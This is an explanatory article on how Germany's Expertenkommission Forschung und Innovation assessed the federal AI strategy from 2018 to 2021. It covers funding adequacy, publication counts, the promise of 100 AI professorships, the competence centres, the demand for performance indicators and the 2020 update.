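# The Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation's assessment of Germany's federal AI strategy

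## The commission and the federal AI strategy of 2018

The Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation (EFI, Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation) is an independent panel of six professors that has reported annually since 2008 to Germany's federal government on the country's research and innovation. On 15 November 2018 the government adopted a national strategy for artificial intelligence, the *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz*, and planned to spend about €3 billion on it up to 2025. The commission has assessed the strategy several times since, beginning in February 2019, when it judged the sum adequate and much of the content vague. Its 2018 report had already called for a national AI strategy, and its chair had co-written a paper on what such a strategy should contain.

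### The commission

The commission's work rests on a decision of 22 June 2006 by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, under which the government submits a report on research, innovation and technological performance to parliament every year. According to the cover note to the Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2021* (2021), an independent group of scholars writes the report and takes responsibility for it. In 2021 the members delivered their text on 24 February, and the research ministry forwarded it to the Bundestag on 16 June. The government responds in its own reporting on the High-Tech Strategy, its umbrella programme for research and innovation. The recommendations are not binding and take effect only if ministries or parliament adopt them.

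The members are mostly economists and management scholars, which helps explain why they look at incentives, competition and whether public money goes where it does most good when they assess technology policy. They have an office in Berlin, with seven staff in 2018 besides student assistants, and also draw on researchers at their own chairs. Dietmar Harhoff of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition was chair for the Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands* (2019), which contains the first assessment of the AI strategy. Uwe Cantner, an economist at Jena, chaired the commission in 2021 and 2024. Irene Bertschek, who works on the digital economy at the research institute ZEW in Mannheim, was an ordinary member in 2021 and chair by 2026. Only Cantner and Katharina Hölzle sat on both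 the 2019 and 2021 panels, so criticism that recurs over the years does not simply come from the same six people repeating themselves.

### What the commission and its chair asked for

The Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands* (2018) covered AI as one of its main topics, under the heading of autonomous systems. By this the commission meant systems that use software and AI methods to solve complex tasks by themselves, and that learn from data and can therefore act in unfamiliar situations without human intervention. The commission thought Germany was well placed overall and had an internationally competitive basis for developing self-driving vehicles. In other applications, it saw German developers as behind the market leaders, while other countries were making AI a high priority in research and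 industrial policy.

The commission asked the government to develop a national AI strategy to strengthen Germany's scientific and technological competitiveness. It also asked the Bundestag to set up an *Enquete-Kommission*, an inquiry in which members of parliament sit with outside experts, to examine ethics, data protection, data security and competition in relation to autonomous systems and AI. The leaders of the governing parties' parliamentary groups had agreed on an AI inquiry by May 2018, and it began work that September. It is hard to say how far the commission's request influenced their decision.

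In the same chapter, the commission warned that German policy's heavy concentration on what German industry was already good at could get in the way of opening up new fields. It advised the government to fund all areas of application. Where companies used data to keep others out of a market, it also wanted competition authorities to treat that data as an "essential facility", an asset that a dominant firm must share with rivals who cannot do without it.

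In May 2018 Harhoff went into much more detail in a paper written outside the commission, for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. In *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) described Germany as a latecomer. They argued that the country had traditional strengths in basic AI research, but that politicians and many research institutes had reacted too slowly to machine learning, and most large companies had yet to build AI into their research plans.

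Harhoff and his co-authors counted €77 million in federal spending on machine learning between late 2017 and mid-2021, plus €30 million in institutional funding for the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a public-private institute. The total of €107 million over roughly four years came to about €27 million a year, which they estimated would pay some 335 researchers. They called the figure conservative because other technology programmes also supported some AI work that could not be separated out. By comparison, the state of Baden-Württemberg alone was putting €100 million into a single AI research alliance, Cyber Valley. They suspected that Germany was spending less than Britain or France but acknowledged that they had no comparable figures.

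The paper calls for more research funding, but its central idea is an AI "ecosystem" in which researchers, start-ups, established firms and investors work closely together and learn from one another. It argues that nobody can predict how AI research will develop over five or ten years. Few had foreseen the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A government that picks one technique or application will therefore probably pick badly. It does better to let different approaches compete for funding and to build up the people, data and computing power that any of them would need. The paper does not call for spreading money evenly, however, because it forecasts that deep learning will stay especially important in the medium term.

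Several of their proposals were quite concrete:

- a programme to bring 100 researchers back from abroad, or to recruit them anew, with AI among the fields that would have priority
- publicly funded laboratories where smaller firms could try out AI cheaply
- pools of shared data, open only to companies that contributed data of their own
- secure long-term access to specialised AI chips, in a market that American manufacturers dominated
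- close cooperation with France as the motor of a European strategy

The authors' most important request for the later history was that the strategy set milestones with concrete, relevant and measurable benchmarks. They suggested tracking how strongly German institutes attract leading researchers from abroad, the number and quality of patents, visibility at the main AI conferences, venture capital, the founding of companies, and the number and growth of firms with strong AI skills. They also wanted the government to say openly where progress fell short.

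### From the coalition agreement to the cabinet decision

In their 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats, their Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats promised to make Germany a world leader in AI research. According to a Bundestag paper, they planned a national research consortium and a publicly run AI centre with France, accompanied by a national "master plan" for AI. On 10 April 2018, at the EU's "Digital Day", Germany joined 23 other member states and Norway in a declaration on AI. Chancellor Angela Merkel invited experts to a hearing on 29 May.

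On 18 July the cabinet adopted key points for a strategy. The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2018) had already set out most of the later themes in them: more centres for machine learning, new AI chairs at selected universities, faster transfer of research results into companies, and a research network with France. It did not say how many chairs there would be, and it promised them only within the limits of the constitution, because universities are mainly the responsibility of the federal states (Länder). Each ministry would have to cover any additional costs from its existing budget and financial plan.

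Consultation followed over the summer and autumn through an online procedure and expert forums, including one in Berlin on 13 September about research. The digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the key points. Its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten der Bundesregierung für eine Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) called them a possible basis for a successful strategy that would take account of the necessary investment in research and development. According to the government, the vast majority of responses on research approved of its broad, decentralised approach. Respondents also called for more work on making algorithms transparent.

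The plan for a physical centre with France was dropped during these months. On 1 October the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported that the governments would build a virtual network instead, because agreeing on a site within Germany alone had proved too difficult. The Länder each had their own interests, while researchers wanted a place that sought-after specialists would move to. Members of the Free Democrats, then in opposition, asked the government about this. In *Zukunft des geplanten deutsch-französischen Zentrums für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), the Bundesregierung replied that no search for a site had taken place, so none could have failed, and that the network was in no way a substitute. This is hard to reconcile with the coalition agreement, which had spoken of erecting a centre. The government's practical argument for the network was that existing institutes could start quickly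 and would not have to hand work over to a new central body.

The cabinet adopted the finished strategy on 15 November. The federal government informed the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder, the same day in a letter from the economics minister, Peter Altmaier (Bundesregierung 2018). He had presented the strategy jointly with the ministers for research and labour. The OECD later counted Germany among the first countries to adopt a national AI strategy. This is compatible with Harhoff's description of Germany as a latecomer, since he and his co-authors were comparing it with the handful of countries that had moved earlier.

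### What the strategy promised

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) has three goals of equal rank. The first is to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and so help secure Germany's competitiveness. The second is to ensure that AI is developed and used responsibly and for the common good. The third is to integrate AI into society ethically, legally, culturally and institutionally, through public dialogue and active policy. The strategy divides these goals into fourteen more specific aims and assigns measures to twelve fields of action, from research and start-ups to data, standards and public administration.

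The strategy defines AI broadly, covering systems that draw logical conclusions, software that stores expert knowledge, pattern recognition including machine learning, robotics, and interaction between people and machines. The first two belong to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, whereas neural networks learn from data and fall under machine learning. The strategy ranks none of these above the others. It states that reliable predictions about the course of AI research are impossible, so the government will build a broad and dynamic ecosystem instead of concentrating on individual approaches or applications. Harhoff and his co-authors had made this argument in almost the same words in their May paper.

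The 2019 federal budget allocated a total of €500 million to the strategy for 2019 and the following years. Together with part of the planned growth in research spending, this was to yield about €3 billion for 2018 to 2025. The government hoped this money would prompt business, science and the Länder to add at least as much again, but they had made no commitments, and the government still had to start talks with them.

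Spread evenly over seven years, €3 billion comes to roughly €430 million a year, about sixteen times what Harhoff and his co-authors had estimated for federal AI funding. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because their estimate covered a narrow set of research funding, while the €3 billion had to serve twelve fields of action, and some of the measures were already under way and in the financial plan. Members of the Deutscher Bundestag therefore asked how the sum broke down by year and how much of it would go to additional measures. They also confronted the government with criticism from associations and the press that €500 million a year was too little, a criticism the Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation did not share.

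Others later judged the strategy by a few of its many measures, the best known being the promise of at least 100 additional AI professorships. Bitkom had been asking for at least 40. The government's wording of the promise varied in firmness. The strategy says "We want to create", the government's reply to the Free Democrats says it was examining with the Länder how to set up the posts, and in a speech on the strategy the government simply announced that it was creating 100. It is also hard to establish whether a given professorship is additional, because there was no baseline count. Asked how many AI chairs Germany already had, the government replied that statistics do not usually record subfields of computer science, and that it is hard to tell from a chair's name what its holder teaches.

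The strategy planned a national research network of at least twelve centres and application hubs. Much of it already existed, including the DFKI, the centres for big data and four newer centres in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund and Tübingen. The government meant to expand these and add others. It rejected a single large cluster, arguing that German expertise and the firms that would use it were scattered across the country. It wanted a long-term funding agreement with the Länder, and it promised to immediately appoint an advisory council with international members to evaluate the centres and develop them further.

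The government planned to transfer AI to smaller firms largely through the Mittelstand 4.0 centres, which it had set up across the country in the preceding years to help small and medium-sized companies with digitalisation. At least 20 "AI trainers" would work from the centres in 2019, and the centres would reach at least 1,000 companies a year. This target of about 50 firms per trainer seems feasible, but it measures contacts, which may not change what a firm does.

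The strategy kept the network with France as a "virtual centre", with a yearly call for joint basic research, staff exchanges, shared doctoral programmes and clusters for industries such as healthcare and mobility. The government also promised a German AI observatory to follow the spread of AI and its effects on work and society. Separately, regular monitoring would record how many companies used AI, total sales of AI applications, and where data and hardware came from. Such figures can track the spread of AI through the economy, but measuring the strategy's contribution would also require knowing what firms would have done without it.

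The government intended to revise the strategy in early 2020. The revision, the Bundesregierung's *Fortschreibung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), followed that December, with planned funding up to about €5 billion.

The government and the May paper disagreed on measurable targets. The Free Democrats had cited another study, from the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which blamed the weakness of earlier German strategies on vague aims, and they asked what criteria the government would use to check its success. The government pointed to its fourteen aims and twelve fields of action and concluded that the criticism did not apply. It added that AI was developing so fast that defining detailed output criteria would serve little purpose for the time being. The speed of the field is a fair reason to revise indicators often, but a weaker reason to have none, because several of those that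 Harhoff and his co-authors had proposed, such as patents or the founding of companies, do not depend on which AI technique is ahead.

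## The 2019 assessment: adequate money, vague plans

The commission handed its annual report for 2019 to Chancellor Merkel on 27 February, about fifteen weeks after the cabinet adopted the AI strategy. The report covers the strategy in a five-page chapter.

### What the commission approved of

The Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation wrote that the planned €3 billion "erscheint angemessen" (appears adequate). It offered no calculation and added only, in an endnote, that China and the United States were investing far more. Harhoff came closer to giving a reason in *Impulsbeitrag zum Forschungsgipfel*, a speech to that year's research summit of leading figures from politics, business and science. He called the sum adequate but not lavish, and argued that nobody could seriously expect Germany to match a country four or ten times its size. His argument explains why the commission did not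 call for spending on an American or Chinese scale, but it does not show that €3 billion was a better figure than €2 billion or €5 billion.

Still, in the same annual report the commission judged the budget for a new federal innovation agency too small and warned that federal research spending would not be enough to reach the government's target of 3.5 percent of GDP for research and development. Its approval of the AI budget was therefore more than politeness, although it rested on expert judgement rather than analysis.

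The commission also regarded the strategy as an important foundation for research, transfer and application, despite the long time it had taken to write. It liked that the ministries for research, the economy and labour had worked on a joint document, which could serve as a basis for further cooperation. It praised the attention to social and ethical questions and welcomed the Bundestag inquiry it had asked for a year earlier. It was fairly relaxed about jobs. Early studies had counted the tasks that machines might take over. Newer ones, which also accounted for the ways AI complements human work and raises incomes, projected that demand for labour in Germany would rise. At the summit, Harhoff warned that ethics alone would not be enough, because a world champion in ethics without technical ability was as questionable as a technical champion with no respect for privacy.

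### Publication counts and the late turn to neural networks

The government had described Germany's starting position in AI without data, so the commission gathered some. It searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for papers from 1988 to 2018 containing keywords typical of symbolic or neural AI. It explained the difference using the example of a system that recognises cats in pictures. For a symbolic system, someone has to write down, as exactly as possible, the combinations of colours and shapes that make up a cat. A neural system derives the rules itself by comparing many photographs with their correct labels.

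The number of papers on neural AI rose steeply after 2012, when a team using a neural network won the ImageNet Challenge, an image recognition competition. The United States and China had published the most papers on both kinds of AI combined, and Chinese researchers had concentrated on neural AI in recent years. Britain, Germany and France led in Europe. Together, the EU countries among the top twenty had published more than either the United States or China, but the commission cautioned that combining them made sense only if Europe's research area and single market had no frictions. The total presumably included Britain, which was about to leave the EU.

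Counts of this kind give a fair idea of how much a country's researchers publish and of when their attention shifted. They are much weaker evidence of who is ahead:

- Adding up thirty years of papers gives a lot of weight to work from before 2012.
- Large countries publish more simply because they are large.
- A keyword search misses papers that use other terms, and companies do not publish everything they develop.
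- Quantity is no guide to quality. In its next chapter, the commission found that papers from projects with grants from the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main funder of basic research, were of lower quality than their counterparts in Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States.

The commission's sharpest criticism of past policy was that the federal government had long persisted in funding symbolic AI almost exclusively. The research ministry did not hold a competition for centres of machine learning until 2017, and the four winners received about €2 million a year each, or €8 million a year in total. This first federal programme for machine learning was modest. The roughly €430 million a year planned under the AI strategy is more than fifty times as much, though that sum had to cover far more than research centres.

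The evidence for "almost exclusively" is weak. Publication counts don't show what the government paid for, and the commission gave no breakdown of earlier federal funding by type of AI. Such a breakdown would be difficult to produce because, according to the research service of the Bundestag, the ministry funded AI mainly through a general programme for information and communication technology until autumn 2017. The charge of lateness is easier to support. Harhoff told the summit that German politicians had taken almost four years to notice machine learning after the breakthroughs of Geoffrey Hinton and others, while Google had hired Hinton and his team within months of their publication.

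### Starting point, timetable and yardsticks

Several of the commission's objections concerned whether anyone could tell if the strategy was working. The commission argued that the government needed a reliable, quantitative analysis of Germany's strengths and weaknesses in AI to follow the country's progress, and that none existed. At least some of the data were available. Official statistics did not record AI chairs, but a study that the Bundesregierung (2019) cited in November had counted 192 AI-focused professorships at German universities as of February, along with 22 planned ones and 75 degree programmes.

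The commission also called urgently for an implementation plan with a date, milestones and a budget for each measure. Without dates, nobody can tell whether a measure is late. The government did not yet have such a plan. In an answer to parliament at the start of February, it promised to work out a fund for digital work and society, and trial spaces for AI in companies, by the end of the year, including a detailed timetable.

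The government had also not named any metrics for judging success. The commission wanted it to present some immediately, and pointed to a paper by Stefan Heumann and Nicolas Zahn that discussed performance indicators for national AI strategies. It advised having an independent body do the monitoring, to make it as objective and transparent as possible. It also advised comparing the results internationally. The comparison matters because a rise in German AI patents, for example, would mean little if other countries' patents were rising faster.

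Opposition parties had already made a similar case. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019), the Free Democrats asked in a December 2018 motion for precise targets and performance indicators, so that the government could change course if necessary. The governing parties and the Left voted the motion down in committee. The similarity is less striking because both the Free Democrats and the commission drew on work from the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which had also published Harhoff's paper.

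Indicators alone could not have shown what the strategy itself had changed. The commission knew this and, in its chapter on the DFG, recommended more studies of effects and causes that met the latest scientific standards. It did not ask for such studies of the AI strategy in 2019, although their absence became a central point in its later assessments.

### Concentration and breadth

The commission viewed the plan for at least twelve competence centres "with scepticism". It wanted the government to use the €3 billion to strengthen existing AI sites and create capable, internationally visible ecosystems. Taken literally, that would have left nothing for the rest of the strategy, but in its summary the commission asked only that the money go "mainly" to existing sites. In the foreword it warned against a *Gießkannenpolitik* (watering-can policy), which spreads a little money everywhere.

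The commission did not spell out in the AI chapter why spreading money thinly does harm, but two other parts of the annual report help explain it. The first concerns the Excellence Strategy, a national competition for large university research clusters. The federal government and the Länder had agreed to fund 45 to 50 clusters but, for political reasons, funded 57 without adding money. The average cluster therefore got 12 to 21 percent less than it would have under the original plan. The commission criticised this, and the Länder might push up the number of AI centres in the same way. The second is the chapter on start-ups, where the commission argued that young technology firms benefit from having research institutes, investors, established companies and other start-ups nearby. It concluded that policy should build on existing or emerging clusters and should not work against concentration.

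The government instead wanted the new chairs to establish AI broadly across the universities. In practice, the two sides disagreed less over centres than their words suggest, since much of the planned network already existed. The commission never called for a single national site, though opposition members later did in a 2021 motion for one central AI campus. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, they cited a $1 billion project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a $2 billion AI park in Beijing.

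The commission wanted to concentrate research but share the results widely. Its foreword rejected spreading funding thinly and, in the same paragraph, called a broad transfer of knowledge necessary. Whether this approach works depends on how well knowledge moves between regions. If companies learn mainly from nearby researchers, as the commission's argument about start-ups implies, a firm in a region without a strong AI site will gain little from a few excellent sites elsewhere. Harhoff strengthened this concern when he told the summit that basic AI research is often inspired by practical use, which makes it difficult to put research and application in different places.

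However, many firms did not need the latest research. In an interview with the newspaper *Die Welt*, reprinted in the Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb's *Medienspiegel Übergabe des Jahresgutachtens 2019 der Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation (EFI)* (2019), Harhoff said that AI was no longer rocket science and was mature enough for medium-sized companies. He suggested that universities of applied sciences, found all over Germany, could develop new forms of applied AI research. Concentrating top research is therefore compatible with spreading know-how about proven methods, but the tension remains for new ones.

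Favouring existing sites has another drawback, which the commission did not discuss. Established institutes tend to carry on with what they know. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, reporting on the assessment, noted that the DFKI had long preferred symbolic AI. If the government had always funded the strongest existing sites, it might have turned to neural networks even later. The 2017 competition is a better model in this respect, because it produced a small number of centres without fixing their locations in advance.

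### Professors and doctoral students

The commission doubted that the government could fill 100 additional AI professorships with good people while the labour market for AI experts was "overheated". The plan would increase the existing 192 posts by about half. Universities would be competing with large technology companies, which Harhoff said were paying researchers astronomical salaries and even letting them publish. In *Die Welt*, he was blunter than the commission and called the plan completely illusory in an "overfished" market.

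The commission wanted to keep the money for the chairs but spread the appointments over a longer period. The money would fund both permanent professorships and tenure-track posts, in which a younger researcher gets a permanent position after a successful trial period. If hiring is slower, universities do not have to take second-best candidates who may then occupy a chair for decades, and people who are still students when the programme starts could still get a chair later. Harhoff feared that hiring everyone at once would send a single "bow wave" of researchers through the system without lasting effect. The drawback of slower hiring is that teaching also expands more slowly, even though the problem to be solved is a shortage of experts.

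To increase the supply of AI experts, the commission recommended that the research ministry award 200 international doctoral scholarships a year for five years and advertise them abroad. It wanted the ministry to coordinate this with ELLIS and CLAIRE, two European AI researchers' initiatives that had drafted plans for international doctoral schools. Harhoff also called for more junior research groups, and hoped to attract talented people from Asia and Africa who would work in Germany at least for a time before returning home. The commission did not estimate how many scholarship holders would stay or what the scholarships would cost. Still, its proposal is a more logical response to a shortage than the government's plan for new professorships, which by themselves create demand for experts long before they train any.

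### Transfer and data

The commission was better at diagnosing the strategy's weakness on transfer than at proposing remedies. Harhoff called the strategy very vague on this point and told the summit that German institutions regularly struggle to turn research into products. Yet the commission's recommendations on AI contain no specific measure for bringing the technology into small and medium-sized firms. In them, the commission objected to general measures such as advice for founders and public venture capital, which it thought diluted the strategy. It did not oppose such help in itself, and in its chapter on start-ups it asked for better conditions for private venture capital. Its point was that a programme for every kind of start-up is not AI policy just because it appears in an AI strategy. Including it makes the strategy look fuller and makes it harder to see what the government is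 doing for AI in particular.

The commission went into more detail on data. The usual methods of machine learning need large sets of training data, and companies in the United States and China had been able to collect these on a large scale because, in the commission's view, data protection there was relatively weak. This put European researchers at a disadvantage, above all in deep learning. The commission did not suggest relaxing European rules. It recommended three other ways of dealing with the problem:

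- better conditions for data pools, in which several organisations combine their data
- a focus on data that Germany has in abundance, especially data from machines, and on data sets of relatively high quality
- a closer look at methods that can learn from little data

The second idea fits an economy with a large manufacturing sector, and Harhoff expected firms to use such data to improve their production processes. But the data belong to many separate companies, which may not want to share them with competitors, so the advantage depends largely on whether the pools are created. Learning from little data was still a research aim. Harhoff said a system needed millions of animal pictures to tell a cat from a giraffe, and he hoped ten per species might one day be enough. In December, two opposition parties had asked for work on the same problem. The commission found the government's plans for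 it vague.

### Europe and the innovation agency

The commission saw cooperation within Europe as Germany's best chance of keeping up with the United States and China, but found that the strategy contained only vague ideas for working with France. It also did not want to lose Britain, the European country with the most AI publications, so it suggested looking at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a research organisation with six sites, from Heidelberg to Barcelona, that several governments set up by treaty. Because such a body stands outside the EU, Britain could belong to it after Brexit. The commission noted that agreements between individual governments are also more flexible and, ideally, less bureaucratic, while EU programmes make it easier to involve institutions from every member state. Harhoff said only that "perhaps" AI research needed institutions like the EMBL.

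The commission's remaining objection concerned the innovation agency, which the cabinet had decided in August 2018 to found to support breakthrough innovations, meaning products or services new enough to change whole markets. The government wanted to give the agency's managers wide freedom to choose and steer projects, on the model of the American defence research agency DARPA, but then announced in the AI strategy that AI would be one of the agency's priorities. The commission considered this a contradiction and insisted that the agency could meet expectations only if it was independent of political instructions. This objection was consistent with the importance the commission gave to AI, since an agency that has to look for breakthroughs where ministers expect them is likely to miss breakthroughs elsewhere.

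### Harhoff's evidence in March 2019

On 20 March Harhoff spoke before the Bundestag's research committee. He put the economic potential of AI at up to €400 billion, according to *Stand der Dinge bei der Schaffung von 100 zusätzlich neuen Professuren* (Cotar, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a written question to the government from the right-wing opposition party AfD. He had explained the number at the research summit, citing a "not untypical" study that projected AI would raise German GDP by about 10 percent by 2030, which would mean some €400 billion more in that year alone.

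This is a forecast of AI's possible overall effect on the economy, so it cannot serve as an estimate of the return on the €3 billion. It is also uncertain, since the commission had written three weeks earlier that reliable scientific studies of AI's economic effects did not yet exist. The commission had also cited consultancies' forecasts for 2030, which included gains of 16 and 26 percent. Harhoff's forecast was more cautious than these, though the forecasts do not all cover the same countries.

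At the summit Harhoff also raised a doubt about the budget that had not appeared in the annual report. According to recent news reports, most of the €3 billion would be shifted from existing funds, and perhaps only €500 million was new. He asked where the government would find the other €2.5 billion, whether it could really just stop the projects now receiving it, and why the strategy did not explain the financing. He warned that the government risked giving the impression of Potemkin villages. He was not asking for a larger sum. But if five-sixths of the money came from existing programmes, the strategy would add far less than €3 billion to federal spending, and the value of the reallocated money would depend on what the government gave up to provide it.

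## What followed: the 2020 update, the professorships and the centres

In September 2019, about six months after the commission asked for an implementation plan with dates and budgets, the opposition party Die Linke (the Left) asked the government what each ministry had done so far. The Bundesregierung (2019) answered with a long list that included sums and starting dates for some measures, such as €24 million for twelve projects on AI in IT security that would begin in early 2020. For others, it reported only that a ministry was making preparations. The defence ministry had no measures to carry out.

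The list lends some support to Harhoff's doubt about how much of the €3 billion was new. The research ministry included two calls for proposals, on AI in communication networks and on electronics for self-driving cars, that it had published in August and September 2018, before the cabinet adopted the strategy. The transport ministry's action plan for the strategy covered federal subsidies for computer games. The government had always meant to draw existing programmes into the strategy, so including them was not deceptive, but it makes the length of the list poor evidence of what the strategy had added.

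### Indicators and the division of the money

The Bundesregierung published a progress report, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, on the strategy's first anniversary in November 2019. It opens with Germany's rank of fifth in the world for AI publications and a 62 percent rise in the number of AI start-ups in a year, to 214. The start-up count dates from June 2019, seven months after the cabinet decision, so the strategy could hardly have affected it much.

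The government also reported that it had opened 15 new research funding schemes and advertised 30 new AI chairs worldwide, and that 33 AI trainers were working with smaller companies. The strategy had planned at least 20 trainers for 2019, so this is one of the few results that can be compared with a target set in advance.

Bitkom complained that month that the government was providing too little money and had got no further than advertising 30 chairs. The commission, by contrast, had called the €3 billion adequate nine months earlier, and its complaints were about how the government would use it.

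The Free Democrats then asked whether the government had developed performance indicators, and when it would use them to evaluate the strategy. They also objected that it had scattered the first €500 million over twelve ministries. The Bundesregierung's reply, *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), named no indicators and described the progress report as the starting point for revising the strategy later that year. The government defended the division of the money by saying that AI has uses in every ministry's field, and said that the ministries for research, the economy and labour jointly coordinated the work. It also reported another €508 million for AI in the 2020 budget, but that sum includes permission to commit money for later years, so ministries could not spend all of it in 2020.

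By November 2020 the Free Democrats were citing the commission's call, made soon after the strategy appeared, for measurable indicators. In the preamble to a new set of questions, they argued that nobody could judge the strategy objectively without criteria, and that the government now wanted to spend a further €2 billion while still lacking measurable results from the first round. The government replied that it was compiling indicators and would keep developing them. Each ministry supervised its own spending under the usual budget rules. Asked about benchmarks for the extra €2 billion, the government said it had not yet decided how to design the measures.

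Budget control of this kind can show whether a ministry spent its money as parliament intended, but not whether German AI research improved. The government also lacked most of the figures needed for the international comparison the commission wanted. It had no detailed comparison of German and foreign AI patents, no statistics on AI researchers moving into and out of the country, and no information on how many AI chairs other countries were creating. It attributed some of these gaps to the lack of a generally accepted definition of AI. That is a real difficulty, but researchers had still managed to count Germany's own AI chairs.

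The Free Democrats also asked whether the government would follow the commission's recommendation on international doctoral scholarships. The government neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. It listed existing programmes for young researchers and mentioned a scheme that the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) was planning for master's and doctoral students from abroad. The scheme had the same aim as the recommendation, but the government did not say how many scholarships it would include.

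### The 2020 update

The cabinet adopted the update on 2 December 2020. The extra €2 billion came from the pandemic stimulus package that the governing coalition had agreed in June. The government had not evaluated the first €3 billion, so it made the increase as a political decision in a crisis, without evidence that the existing AI programmes were working or were short of money.

The Bundesregierung (2020) intended to spend the money on new supercomputers, access to data that researchers and firms had not been able to use, long-term support for the competence centres, and links between the centres and companies in their regions. The ministries still had to draw up a plan for dividing the €2 billion among these purposes, and anything beyond that sum would need full and permanent financing from elsewhere.

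The update groups the government's measures under five headings (expertise, research, transfer and application, regulation, and society), down from the strategy's twelve fields of action. The government added fighting pandemics and protecting the environment and climate as themes, and gave more weight to European and international cooperation. It had earlier consulted experts in seven forums on subjects from mobility to healthcare.

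The passage on monitoring is more specific than anything the government had offered in 2018. It lists indicators for AI use in companies, AI in university teaching, publications compared with other countries, and public attitudes. A survey commissioned by the economics ministry had given the first overview of how German companies used AI, and found that about 6 percent did so in 2019. Further surveys were to follow. The AI observatory, which had started work in March 2020, would publish its first indicators on work and society in 2021.

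This met part of the commission's demand, because anyone can use the repeated surveys to see whether the use of AI is growing. However, the government set no dated targets for these indicators and largely kept control of the monitoring, whereas the commission had wanted an independent body to do it. Bitkom criticised the update for having no priorities or targets, which was much closer to what the commission had said in 2019 than Bitkom's earlier complaint about money. The criticism about targets is fair for most of the update. The criticism about priorities is partly a matter of judgement, because the government chose some new themes but did not say which older ones would matter less.

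### The commission's comment of February 2021

The commission responded in its next annual report, on 24 February 2021, twelve weeks after the cabinet decision. It covered the AI strategy in a few paragraphs of a chapter on current policy, rather than in a full chapter as in 2019. In the heading, it urged the government to press on with implementation.

The Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation "expressly" welcomed the additional money, the wider range of applications, and the European and international networking. It did not suggest that the original €3 billion had been too little. It also wanted close cooperation to continue in the two European research networks, ELLIS and CLAIRE. Its approval of more fields of application is slightly at odds with its 2019 warning against diluting the strategy, although it fits its 2018 advice.

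For basic research, the commission recommended concentrating on both symbolic and neural AI. Two years earlier it had criticised the government for having funded symbolic AI almost exclusively. The positions are compatible, since the government could correct its neglect of neural networks without giving up symbolic AI, but the emphasis had clearly shifted. The commission gave no reason. Most of its members had changed, and the government had since expanded its centres for machine learning, so the old imbalance may have seemed less pressing.

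Researchers disagreed about this. In *KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, a paper for Bitkom that the commission cited, Huber, Huth and Alsabah (2020) reported that some researchers expected symbolic AI to become more important again and that some universities were trying to combine it with neural networks. They nevertheless wanted machine learning to play a central role in the new chairs. The commission's advice does little to settle the question, because the commission did not say how the government should divide money between symbolic and neural AI, which together make up much of the field.

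Its main criticism was that universities had so far created only a fraction of the 100 new professorships, and it saw a considerable need for action. It repeated its earlier advice to make the posts more attractive and to recruit and support more young researchers.

The comment leaves out the competence centres and the indicators for the AI strategy. But in another chapter of the same annual report, the commission still asked that the government's "missions", its large research policy goals, have measurable objectives with dates.

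### The professorships

A professorship at a German university is normally a post of the Land, and the university and the Land decide its subject and who gets it, so the federal government could not create 100 chairs itself. It could pay for prizes, research centres and the first years of a post, and hope that universities would use the money for AI. In November 2020 it told the Free Democrats that it took no part in advertising or filling the chairs and had no information on how far the universities had got with advertising them.

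A graphic that the Bundesregierung published with the update shows where the chairs were to come from:

- 30 Humboldt professorships for AI, which the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation awards to leading researchers working abroad
- 30 chairs at the competence centres
- at least 30 posts from the tenure-track programme of the federal government and the Länder
- at least 10 from other initiatives

The Humboldt professorships started slowly. According to Huber and colleagues, universities had filled two by mid-2020, and one of these was not an additional appointment. The foundation had already chosen a researcher for Tübingen under its ordinary programme, and the appointment then moved to the new AI programme. The government described this more favourably, saying that the selection committee formally confirmed the choice in autumn 2019 because it suited the new programme. But it did not dispute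 the order of events, which implies that the researcher would have come to Tübingen without the AI programme.

Universities nominated 21 candidates in the first two rounds. Seven of them worked in Britain and four in the United States, and three of the 21 were women. With two rounds a year, the foundation would need three or four successful candidates in each to reach 30 by October 2024. That was ambitious but plausible, given the number of nominations.

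At least 30 of the promised 100 chairs would come from the tenure-track programme, whose posts would have existed without the AI strategy. The federal government and the Länder had already approved all 1,000 posts, deliberately without tying them to particular subjects, and the government had no plans to add any for AI. The strategy may have encouraged some universities to use their posts for AI, but a list of appointments doesn't show how many did so because of it.

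The commission ran into this problem when it tried to count the chairs. In autumn 2020 the research ministry spoke of 28 AI-related professorships. The commission noted in an endnote that the ministry had counted chairs from all the projects it funded, including some funded through the tenure-track programme or the Excellence Strategy and not explicitly through the AI strategy. Members of the Deutscher Bundestag asked which programmes had paid for the 28, how many chairs universities had filled in accordance with the strategy, and when all 100 would be in place. On the last question, the Bundesregierung referred them to its reply to the Free Democrats, which gave no date for the full 100.

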